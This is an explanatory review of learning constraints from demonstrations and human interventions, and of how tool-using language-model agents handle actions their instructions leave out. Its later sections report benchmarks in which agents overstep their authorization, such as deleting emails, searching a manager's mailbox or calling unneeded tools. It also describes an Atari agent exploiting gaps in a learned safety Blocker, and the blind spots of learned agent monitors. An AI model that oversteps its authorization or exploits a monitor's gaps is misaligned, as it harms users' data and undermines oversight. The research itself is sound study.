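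The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the expert's whole path is the best permitted one. Suppose also that a changed stretch, followed by the best permitted continuation, earns more total reward than the expert's path. If every step in the stretch were permitted, the stretch and its continuation would form a better permitted path, which contradicts the first assumption. At least one step in the stretch must therefore break the rule. The comparison has to include the later reward because a shortcut that ends in a trap could otherwise look like an improvement.

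In practice the learner has to estimate both the true movements and the best later reward. The proof also doesn't show which step was forbidden. Zhang and colleagues train their network to raise its average forbidden score over the whole stretch, which could raise the scores of allowed steps too, although they report that a large share of the steps in these stretches really were forbidden.

They compared their method with ICSDICE, a 2024 method whose training data may include violations. In four simulated mazes, a planner used each learned map of forbidden areas to find a route to a goal.

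| Maze | Steps in forbidden areas: ICSDICE | Steps in forbidden areas: new method | Steps in forbidden areas: true map | Reward: ICSDICE | Reward: new method | Reward: true map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% | −45.8 | −55.6 | −58.2 |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% | −63.4 | −68.5 | −70.2 |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% | −47.1 | −48.3 | −48.5 |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% | −56.4 | −62.4 | −68.3 |

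The planner that used the true map occasionally broke the rule because the controller following its route cut across corners. ICSDICE earned the most reward in every maze, but only by crossing forbidden areas more often. The new method reduced these crossings but did not eliminate them.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each learned map overlapped with the true one, dividing the area marked as forbidden in both maps by the area marked as forbidden in at least one. The average was 0.71 for their method and 0.43 for ICSDICE. But they converted every method's scores into a map by marking the highest 15% as forbidden. The comparison therefore shows that their method was better at locating the forbidden areas, but not that it could determine how much to forbid, which is harder without negative examples.

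On five more complex simulated robots, the new method reduced average violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. In one ant task, the robot spent 15 of every 1,000 steps in the forbidden area instead of 82 and earned slightly more reward. In another ant task, violations fell from 88 to 3, while the reward fell by about 10%.

A learner may need much less data if the designer already knows the form of the constraint. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues specified that the robot must stay in front of a line and had the learner estimate the line's position from one demonstration. The true position was −3. The learner estimated −2.98 for the cheetah. For the ant, it estimated −2.05, which wrongly forbade a strip of permitted ground. ICSDICE estimated −3.99 for the ant, which wrongly permitted a forbidden strip.

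### Prohibitions that leave no trace

None of these methods can detect a prohibition that doesn't change what the demonstrator does. In Scobee and Sastry's nine-by-nine grid, one of the forbidden actions was a diagonal move up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so an expert would almost never have made that move even if it were allowed. The algorithm therefore didn't learn that the move was forbidden, and more demonstrations of the same task would hardly help.

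Suppose an office agent watches a user who needs to free up 10 gigabytes quickly. The user deletes 400 small files but keeps a 12-gigabyte video, even though deleting the video alone would have freed enough space. The agent can infer that the video is probably protected. The user also keeps a tiny tax document, but the agent can't infer from this whether the document is protected, because deleting it would have freed almost no space. If the agent's next job is to clear out old files, it may consider deleting the tax document first.

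*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses active learning to address the large number of demonstrations that existing methods may need. In principle, a learner that can request demonstrations could ask for a trip on which the uncertain cell would be useful. In the office, it would ask the user to show how to clear out old files before the learner does it. The learner still has to identify the right task, and the request takes the user's time.

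A learned constraint may also forbid more than the real danger. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods recover both the failures and the states from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a car that can slow down by 5 metres per second each second needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Its driver will never travel at that speed within 40 metres of a wall, so a learner will forbid it. A car with brakes twice as strong could safely be 25 metres away, but the learned constraint would forbid that too. A constraint learned from the second car would let the first one crash. The results with transferred constraints may therefore depend on how similarly the robots move.

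Sometimes another agent's behaviour reveals a limit that an agent's own demonstrations don't. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) studies robots that work together and must infer each other's physical limits. With two mobile robot arms, the share of limits the learner got wrong fell from 19% after one demonstration to 0.9% after eight. In a similar test with fixed arms, observing both partners gave roughly half the error of observing only the limited one, because the other robot had to adjust to what its partner couldn't do.

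These experiments used robots with a known, numerical reward. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested language-model agents on a related problem, in which users leave requirements unstated and the agent can discover them by exploring a simulated environment. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of 205 scenarios. This result doesn't measure constraint inference, because the agents had no demonstrations to learn from and some of the requirements concerned things like accessibility. An agent that learned by watching its user would also get only a rough idea of the reward from a request like "free up some space", so it would have to guess how much the user would have gained by deleting each file they left alone.

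## Human interventions as rare negative evidence

A user watching the office agent can refuse a deletion, which provides the negative evidence missing from the demonstrations. Suppose the agent tries to delete notes.txt in /project/tmp and the user stops it. Rules B and C both allow that deletion, so this single refusal rules out both and leaves only rule A. If the user instead stops the agent from deleting a draft elsewhere in /project, the refusal rules out only C, because B doesn't allow that deletion.

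Suppose the agent starts by assigning probabilities of 1% to A, 9% to B and 90% to C. The three permitted deletions don't change these probabilities, because a program picked those files at random. If the human refuses to let the agent delete notes.txt, the probability of A rises to 100%. If the human instead refuses to let it delete the draft, A rises only to 10% and B to 90%, so the agent would still probably treat notes.txt as deletable.

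A refusal is less informative if the agent considers more rules. The rule "any file in /project except notes.txt" is also consistent with the refusal of notes.txt, and if the user might protect files one by one for unrelated reasons, the agent could need a separate refusal for each protected file. A child whose parent answers "What?" similarly has to work out what was wrong. But if the agent has 1,000 candidate rules, each slightly wider than the one before, it can find the right one with ten questions by asking each time about a file that only the wider half of the remaining rules allow.

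### Counterexamples in theory

*Negative Data in Learning Languages* (Jain and Kinber, 2007) surveys what different kinds of negative evidence add to Gold's model. In the version closest to a refusal, the learner sees a text of positive examples, and a teacher also checks each guess. If the guess includes strings outside the target language, the teacher names one of them.

With this help, a learner can identify every indexed family, which is a list of languages with a single program that can test whether any string belongs to any language on the list. Four of the classes that Gold showed to be unlearnable from text, ranging from the regular languages to the primitive recursive ones, are indexed families. Gold's identification by enumeration works because the teacher refutes the overly broad guesses that a text never contradicts.

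| Negative evidence added to a text | What the learner gains |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of arbitrary non-members | Nothing |
| One non-member drawn at random | Some classes that it could not identify from text |
| A counterexample to each over-broad guess | Every indexed family |
| All non-members, as from an informant | Every indexed family, and some classes for which counterexamples are not enough |
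| Two non-members chosen by a teacher who knows the target | Every language that a program can list |

An arbitrary negative example can be useless because every candidate language may already exclude it. For example, when a user forbids deleting a file outside /project, the agent learns nothing if every rule it is considering already forbids that. Two negative examples chosen by a teacher can help more than a full informant, which labels every string, but only because the teacher can use them as a code. The choice of string could stand for the number of the correct grammar, for instance. Few users would send an agent coded messages, so the results for counterexamples are a better guide to ordinary refusals.

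A counterexample near the boundary can greatly reduce how often a learner must change its guess. In the earlier example with strings of a's, the target is either Ln, which contains strings of up to n letters, or L∞, which contains strings of every length. A learner can begin by guessing L∞. Suppose the teacher always names the shortest string outside the target. If that string has six letters, the target must be L5, and the learner changes its guess only once. If the teacher can name any string outside the target and picks one with a million letters, the learner knows only that the limit is lower. It must then widen its guess as longer strings appear, with no fixed bound on the number of changes. Jain and Kinber give the same example using numbers.

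They also consider a teacher who names only counterexamples no longer than the longest positive example so far. For L5, every string that short belongs to the target, so the teacher never has a counterexample to give and Gold's impossibility result applies again. A user who checks only the kinds of deletion they have already made could leave an agent in much the same position.

Jain and Kinber's *Learning Languages from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples* also studies a teacher who says only that a guess is too broad, without naming a wrong string. For identification in the limit, this teacher is just as powerful as one who gives a counterexample, because the learner can find one by guessing the strings of the rejected language one at a time until the teacher rejects one. The office agent would do this by proposing deletions file by file.

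But the teacher in these results examines the whole guess, while a user sees only what the agent does. If an agent has adopted rule C but happens to delete only .tmp files, the user has nothing to refuse. The theoretical teacher also never misses an error, so any guess it doesn't object to stays within the target.

### Taking over the controls

Robot researchers often collect interventions by letting a person take control when something goes wrong. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) used this method to train a car to weave between stationary vehicles. A policy first learned from 10,000 of a human driver's actions. The policy then drove while the human watched. The human took over when the car got into an unsafe position and handed back control once it was safe. Only the actions the human took while in control went into the next round of training.

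In tests on a real car with simulated obstacles, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road. A policy that only copied demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times, while a policy trained with an older method that switched control at random had one collision and left the road once. Kelly and colleagues warn that there was too little test driving to draw firm conclusions from these differences.

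The researchers also used the takeovers to estimate where the boundary lay. The policy consisted of several neural networks. Whenever the human driver took over, the researchers recorded how much the networks disagreed, and they averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, the car collided about 12 times as often when it started in a situation above the threshold as when it started below it. The timing of the takeovers therefore provided information that the driver's steering alone did not.

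A learner that copies only an expert's recoveries may not learn to avoid the mistakes that led to them. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a learner that can enter a bad state or avoid it. Each time it enters, the expert takes over and demonstrates the way out. If the learner copies only these demonstrations, it can learn the way out perfectly and still enter the bad state every time.

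Their own method, EIL, also uses the periods when the expert does nothing. It learns a score Q for each action in each situation, with low scores for good actions, and divides the data into three groups:

- Actions well before a takeover count as good enough. They incur a penalty of max(0, Q − B), so their scores should stay below a threshold B.
- The last 15 actions before a takeover count as bad. Their penalty is max(0, B − Q), so their scores should be above B.
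- Each action the expert takes while in control should score lower than the alternatives.

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car. The table shows how much driving each method needed before the car consistently made a right turn without crashing, and how jerky its steering was at the end of training. The human driver's jerkiness was 0.0114.

| Method | Steps driven by the expert | Total steps | Jerkiness |
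|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | Never succeeded in 1,680 | Never succeeded in 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

In simulation, EIL learned with less data than any of the other methods. On the real car, it needed twice as many steps as HG-DAgger to stop colliding, but it drove much more smoothly than HG-DAgger, which had learned mostly from sudden recoveries and tended to weave. This suggests that the times when the expert didn't intervene were useful mainly for teaching the car what acceptable driving looked like. The real-car test covered one turn with one car, and the researchers had told the expert to intervene as consistently as possible.

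### Training a program to refuse

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used human refusals to train a separate program called a Blocker. An agent learned to play Atari games while a person watched every frame for about four and a half hours. When the agent chose an action that would cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The Blocker learned from these decisions and then permanently took over from the person.

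In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without a single catastrophe. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An early version of the Blocker seemed to work until the agent learned that it could earn more points by dying in a corner at the top of the screen, which the Blocker apparently did not classify as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, which cut the death rate to a twentieth. A few labelling errors can therefore matter a great deal when an agent is rewarded for exploiting them.

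Other agents received the penalties without having their actions blocked, and they never completely stopped causing catastrophes. Even an agent that had mastered Pong under the Blocker sometimes forgot what it had learned, and its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. Learning from a refusal once may therefore not be enough if the agent's training continues.

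### What makes the supervisor step in

A supervisor may intervene because an action is forbidden or because they would have done something else. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) compares two rules for intervening, using a trained program to supervise a simulated car. When the supervisor intervened whenever the car's action differed from its own, it kept the car behind a slower vehicle and interventions remained frequent. When it intervened only if its own action had a higher estimated value, the car learned to overtake and interventions soon became rare. An agent that treated every intervention under the first rule as a prohibition would conclude that overtaking was forbidden.

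The meaning of a supervisor's silence also depends on how the supervisor decides when to intervene. The experiments in *RLIF* (2023) include simulated supervisors who take control at random for 30%, 50% or 85% of the steps, and others who are likely to take control when the expert's action would be sufficiently better than the agent's. Silence from a random supervisor gives no information about the agent's action, but silence from the second kind suggests that the action was at least close to the expert's in value.

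More recent methods still depend on an assumption of this kind. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) examines how a learner can recover an expert's policy when the feedback is as simple as an emergency stop. In its theoretical model, each action in each situation has a fixed probability of triggering the stop, and the learner can recover the policy only if those probabilities meet certain conditions. Its experiments also include human reaction delays, which violate the model because the stop then depends on what happened earlier. The learner starts with a policy that already encodes some knowledge of the task. By contrast, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, train mobile robots from live interventions and demonstrations, with no reward and no earlier training.

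### When silence counts as approval

EIL and the Blocker both treat an action as acceptable if nobody stopped it. But a supervisor may be away, tired or too slow, or may not realise that a deleted file was important. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 deletions, of which 100 are forbidden, and the supervisor stops 30 of those. If the agent treats silence as approval, it labels 970 deletions as acceptable, including 70 that were forbidden. It would estimate that only 3% of its attempted deletions were forbidden, when the true figure is 10%.

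The error is worse if the 100 forbidden deletions all look alike to the agent. It then has 70 apparent approvals and 30 refusals of the same kind of action, so a classifier that follows the majority will permit such deletions. More data of the same sort would only make the classifier more confident that they are allowed.

This is positive-unlabeled learning with the labels reversed, since the refusals are known examples of what is forbidden and everything else is unlabeled. If the user never stops a permitted deletion, the agent can use Elkan and Noto's correction to estimate what share of these deletions are forbidden. It divides the share that the user stopped by q, the share of forbidden deletions that the user catches. Here both are 30%, so the agent correctly concludes that all of these deletions are forbidden. If it thought q was 60%, it would conclude that only half were, and it couldn't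 tell from the refusals alone which value of q is right. A developer could estimate q by having the agent propose deletions known to be forbidden, with no real files at risk, and counting how many the user stops. The estimate would still be wrong for deletions that are harder to spot than the test cases.

How much an agent learns from a user's silence about one kind of deletion depends on how attentive the user is. Suppose the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to deleting log files being forbidden, and the user never objects to a permitted deletion. The table shows the agent's updated probability when the user says nothing.

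| Forbidden deletions that a watching user stops | After one silent deletion | After ten | After ten, if there is a 20% chance that nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | almost 0% | 17% |
| 20% | 44% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 49% | 45% | 46% |

The last column matters most for an agent that works alone for long periods. If there is a 20% chance that nobody is watching at all, the chance that the deletions are forbidden never falls below about 17%, however many go unchallenged. The agent can't treat each silence as separate evidence, because the same absence would explain them all. Approvals from users who click through prompts without reading them create a similar problem.

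A refusal is much stronger evidence than silence. If a user refuses 20% of forbidden deletions and mistakenly refuses 1% of permitted ones, a single refusal raises the chance that a deletion is forbidden from 50% to 95%. It would take about 14 deletions without a refusal to bring it back to 50%, even if the user was definitely watching.

When Spencer and colleagues made their simulated expert very tolerant, the learner received almost no corrections and failed to learn. A very strict expert slowed learning, because the learner seldom got far enough into bad situations to learn what to avoid. In another simulation, the expert often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, and both EIL and HG-DAgger levelled off at a lower performance than they might have reached.

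### Why refusals become scarce

An agent can receive refusals only for things it tries to do, so interventions are not a random sample of examples. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner can identify any countable class with a chance of error that falls exponentially with the number of examples, but their result assumes that labelled examples, both positive and negative, are drawn at random. If the agent never has a reason to delete the tax records, months of supervision will not reveal that the user protects them, and the agent may first try to delete them when nobody is watching.

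Many interventions also come too late. Kelly and colleagues say their method is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise and react to danger. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent. They contrast these with losing a point in Pong, where the critical mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. A person who stepped in just before the point was lost could not save it, and the agent might learn to avoid the wrong action. An office agent can wait for permission before deleting a file, but if the user objects only after finding the file gone, the objection can only help protect later files.

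As the agent improves, refusals become rarer still. Kelly and colleagues collected fewer human actions in their last round of training because the car seldom needed rescuing. Saunders and colleagues calculated what this does to the cost of supervision:

time = seconds per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took about 0.8 seconds over each decision, and the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 decisions. At that rate, collecting the 120 examples the Blocker needed would take about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about once in 100,000 decisions. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take about 110 days of continuous watching, and a bored supervisor would presumably miss some of them. A falling rate of interventions can therefore mean either that the agent has become safer or that its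 supervisor has stopped paying attention.

Saunders and colleagues suggest collecting refusals early, from agents that deliberately seek out catastrophes, perhaps in a simulation. They also suggest calling the person only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar or dangerous situation. That would save the person many hours, but the program that decides when to call would have to recognise every new kind of danger without having seen an example of it.

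## How tool-using agents treat actions nobody mentioned

No matter how many demonstrations and refusals an agent has seen, it will eventually face an action that none of them covers. Its developer can have it refuse such actions, go ahead with them, or ask the user.

### Allow-lists learned from past runs

Security researchers derived default-deny rules from examples long before language-model agents existed. In 1996 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues recorded short sequences of the system calls that Unix programs made during normal use, which are requests to the operating system. They treated sequences missing from the record as possible signs of an attack. They needed no examples of attacks, but a legitimate action that a program hadn't performed during the recording could set off a false alarm.

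Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, apply a similar idea to language-model agents. Their system learns from a trial period in which people use the agent normally:

1. It records which tools the agent uses, in what order and with what inputs.
2. It builds a graph of the sequences it has seen. For example, a research agent might list the files in a folder, read some of them and then search the web.
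3. It groups similar inputs to each tool and turns each group into a rule. For text, the rule is a pattern, such as ".txt files in this folder". For numbers, such as the length of an input, it is the range seen in the trial.
4. After the trial, it checks each tool call against both the graph and the rules. If a call doesn't fit, the system raises an alert and interrupts the agent, or shuts it down in serious cases.

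Without the third step, the system would accept only inputs it had already seen. But, as with one-class classifiers, the examples can't show whether the resulting rules are too broad. Abaev and colleagues describe one learned pattern, for a file-reading tool, as allowing .txt files in two folders. The pattern they print also includes an option that matches any path without spaces, so it would accept almost any .txt file. The trial couldn't reveal the difference because every file in it would have passed under either rule.

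Abaev and colleagues tested the system on a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each agent, the system learned from 60 ordinary requests, and they then tested it on 40 others and 10 malicious or misleading ones. Across both agents, it wrongly refused 8 of the 80 ordinary test requests and missed 2 of the 20 bad ones. It also flagged six ordinary requests in which the language model had made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. The researchers reasonably count these separately, but a user would still have seen 14 of the 80 ordinary requests fail.

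Twenty bad requests are too few to measure the miss rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Some of the bad requests were also easy to catch, such as one with two @ signs in an email address. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns can't reliably separate harmful instructions from harmless ones when a tool accepts free text.

With only 10 trial requests, the system learned a pattern for a file-writing tool that accepted practically any text, so it could allow nearly everything even though it refuses whatever falls outside its rules. With 60 requests, the pattern was much narrower. A learner that picks the smallest rule that fits would instead start narrow and widen as it saw more requests. This system looks for what the inputs have in common and uses a language model to merge the resulting patterns, and ten varied inputs may have had too little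 in common to produce a narrow one.

A short trial also misses rare but legitimate actions. An action that an agent needs in one run out of 100 has a 55% chance of never appearing in 60 runs. A longer trial would help, but it would also be more likely to record bad behaviour. Abaev and colleagues assume that the trial contains no bad behaviour. They suggest leaving out rare inputs or having IT staff review them, but leaving them out also removes rare legitimate inputs and doesn't remove frequent bad behaviour. If an agent reads private messages every time it drafts an email, the system will learn this as a normal step.

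### Extending a user's earlier choices

A log shows what an agent did, which may not be what its user wanted. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to learn from users' decisions instead. They asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share with which tools, such as passport details with a travel-booking service. Participants could agree or refuse, permanently or just for that occasion, so the learner had negative examples as well as positive ones.

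The program predicts a user's next decision by giving a language model that user's earlier decisions and drawing on those of similar users. Its predictions matched people's choices 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time when it was highly confident. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no history for a user, and a history of one to four requests improved this by 10.8%.

These figures are less impressive when compared with those of a default-allow program, which always shares. Wu and colleagues report that 92.8% of their program's positive predictions were correct and that it found 85.2% of the positive cases. If "positive" means sharing, people chose to share about 70% of the time, so always sharing would have been right that often. Without a history, their program may have been no better than default-allow. Even with a history, it would have shared data in about 15% of the cases where the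 user would have refused.

Accuracy here also means agreement with what people chose, so a program that predicted their decisions perfectly would often share more data than the task required. Participants shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the tool needed it, and about 38% of the time when they correctly thought it didn't.

Other systems turn a single approval into a standing rule, and Yan (2026) describes two of them in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Janus converts one decision into a broader rule, though tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. Conleash reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs. In the office example, one approved deletion wouldn't show which of rules A, B and C to adopt.

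Users can also write standing rules themselves, but someone must still work out what the rules cover. "Never delete anything" should apply even to tools the user has never heard of. Yan built a program that reads a tool's description and classifies what the tool can do, such as deleting files or spending money. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When it referred uncertain cases to the user, the share that could get through without review fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%.

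### How often agents overreach

Many agents have only a user's instruction to guide them, and three benchmarks from 2026 measure how far they go beyond it. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built AuthorizationBench from 44 documented cases of overreach. In one example, a user asks which emails could be archived or deleted, and the agent archives and deletes some of them. For each of 286 tasks, the researchers listed in advance which actions would go beyond the instruction. The agent can finish every task without these actions, but nothing prevents it from taking them.

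Four models attempted every task, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations of model, effort and harness. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents were also not clearly more restrained when an action would do direct harm. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they overreached in 17.9% of runs with direct harm and 20.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. People, by contrast, are less inclined to treat unmentioned actions as allowed when those actions could do harm.

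Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. Their tasks come from known failures or variations on them, and each puts some pressure on the agent, such as a vague instruction or a tedious permitted route. In 118 of the 286 tasks, the pressure is malicious text that the agent encounters while working. These attacks don't account for the result, since in 87 matched pairs agents overreached more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under malicious pressure (17.6%). The researchers may also have missed other kinds of overreach, because they counted only the actions they had listed.

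If agents overreached at this rate while a system like AgentGuardian was learning from its trial runs, about 12 of the 60 runs would contain overreach, and the system could learn to permit those actions.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested 13 models on 648 tasks that offer a tempting shortcut. An agent asked to draft a follow-up email, for example, has the contact details it needs but could also search a manager's mailbox. The most capable models took at least one unauthorized action in 43% to 61% of runs. For 86% of the tasks they analysed, at least one run succeeded without any unauthorized action, so overreach was usually avoidable.

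Cao and colleagues point out that these rates don't apply to ordinary use either. They kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs, by two models, took a shortcut. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest rate, 61%, which the selection may have inflated. A person checked 20 of the finished tasks and found that the permitted route was feasible in only 70% of them.

The models with the lowest overreach rates often got little done. Llama 4 Maverick overreached in 3% of runs but completed only 27% of its tasks. When Cao and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B plan its steps before carrying them out, its overreach fell from 61% to 8%, but the share of runs that both succeeded and stayed within bounds also fell, from 37% to about 21%. In AuthorizationBench, by contrast, completion and overreach were unrelated across the 24 combinations. The two results are compatible because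 three of the four models in AuthorizationBench completed about 95% of tasks, so few runs stayed within bounds only because the agent couldn't do the task.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied access to private data in *OVERACT*. They gave seven models requests such as "check my balance" and compared the tools the models called with the smallest set that would answer each request. On average, the models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as necessary. They were almost perfect on precise requests, but on vague versions of the same requests they called about 2.7 times as many as necessary.

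Some of the extra calls may have been reasonable responses to a vague request. Human judges considered 93% of them unwanted when the request was precise, but only 64% when it was vague. A user who asks how their finances look may well want more than one balance.

Zhang and colleagues also tried telling the models which tools they could use. Listing only the necessary tools almost eliminated the extra calls. When the list also included unnecessary tools, the models used more of them, roughly in proportion to how many were listed. The models apparently treated permission to use a tool as a reason to use it. This makes overly broad permissions riskier, since an agent may use the ones it doesn't need. Asking the models to justify each planned call made the problem slightly worse, but asking them to remove unjustified calls helped.

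All three benchmarks give agents instructions rather than demonstrations. They can show that an agent that is asked for an account balance also reads the transaction history, but they can't show which other files an agent would delete after seeing a user delete three. A direct test would show an agent a few permitted deletions, vary whether the user or a random program had picked the files, and record what the agent then deleted without asking.

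### Asking the user

An agent can ask the user about an action its instructions don't mention instead of guessing whether it's allowed. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% when they didn't. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But asking may not have caused the lower rate, because agents may ask mostly when the boundary is easy to notice. The user was also a language model, which had a list of the forbidden actions and instructions to refuse them.

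Real users are less reliable. In August 2026 Yan studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks. One group approved or refused every action, and another saw only those a model referred to them. The rest set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

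| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the group that wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. Its difference from the group with a model reviewer was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time either. They did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, users approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

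It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more. They may have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed a check. Part of the difference in approvals arises because the more cautious people who chose "never" weren't asked. But this can't explain why more overreach went through in total. The groups were also not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules.

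"Overreach" here means an action the assigned task didn't call for, though some participants may have wanted it. All 31 people in the rule-writing group who were asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved the call, which could well have been useful. Once a user has knowingly approved an action, it is hard to say the agent lacked permission. It is more worrying that 15 of 31 approved a public post saying they were travelling.

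Wu and colleagues' results also show the preference for "ask". When the task required the data, about 55% of participants' answers applied only to that occasion. People seem reluctant to decide in advance what an agent may do, perhaps because they can't foresee the cases a rule would cover. Their reluctance is reasonable, but it gives a learner little to generalize from unless the learner treats each answer as evidence about similar cases.

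### What each default costs

Suppose the office agent finds 100 files that its rules don't cover. The user would want 80 of them deleted and the other 20 kept, but the agent can't tell which are which. If it refuses to delete an unwanted file, the user spends a minute dealing with it. Answering a question takes the user about eight seconds, the average time per action in Yan's group that approved everything.

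The table gives the total time lost, in minutes. Its last column assumes the user makes mistakes at the same group's rates, approving 40% of the deletions they should refuse and refusing 6% of those they should approve.

| Time lost for each file wrongly deleted | Default-allow | Default-deny | Ask a user who is always right | Ask a user who makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10 | 80 | 13 | 22 |
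| 3 minutes | 60 | 80 | 13 | 42 |
| 10 hours | 12,000 | 80 | 13 | 4,818 |

Default-allow loses the least time if the user can restore a file from the recycle bin in 30 seconds, but by far the most if replacing a file takes ten hours. Asking loses little time when the user is always right. If the user makes mistakes, asking loses the least time only when each wrong deletion takes between about one and a half and eight minutes to fix. Above that, the agent should refuse, because the user will approve about eight deletions that they later regret.

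The error rates are only illustrative, because Yan's participants had no real files at stake and may have wanted some of the actions they approved. People might be more careful with their own files, but they might also stop reading the questions after answering many of them.

An agent that can tell the files apart should treat them differently. Zhang and colleagues use a standard formula in OverAct to explain when an agent should call a tool, and it applies here too. If the agent can't ask, it should delete a file only when the probability that the user would permit this is greater than

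cost of a wrong deletion / (cost of a wrong deletion + cost of a wrong refusal)

Suppose a wrong refusal to delete a file wastes one minute of the user's time. To minimize the expected time lost, an agent should delete the file only if the probability that the user wants it deleted is above 33% when a wrong deletion takes 30 seconds to fix, 75% when it takes three minutes, and 99.8% when it takes ten hours. Moving files to a recycle bin instead of erasing them makes mistakes faster to fix, so it can help more than a somewhat better guess about what the user wants.

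If a wrong deletion would lose ten hours of work, asking a user who makes mistakes is better than refusing only when the agent is already about 99.7% sure that the user would permit the deletion. Below that, the risk of a mistaken approval outweighs the minute saved. An agent that asks whenever it is unsure may therefore be less safe than one that refuses, especially if it asks about valuable files.

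The agent could save time by applying each answer to similar files. Suppose the 100 files form ten groups of ten, and the user would treat all the files in a group alike. Ten questions would then take 80 seconds instead of 13 minutes. The user who makes mistakes would still lose eight files on average, but each mistake would delete ten at once. If the agent groups the files badly, even a correct answer about one file can lead it to delete others that the user wanted to keep.
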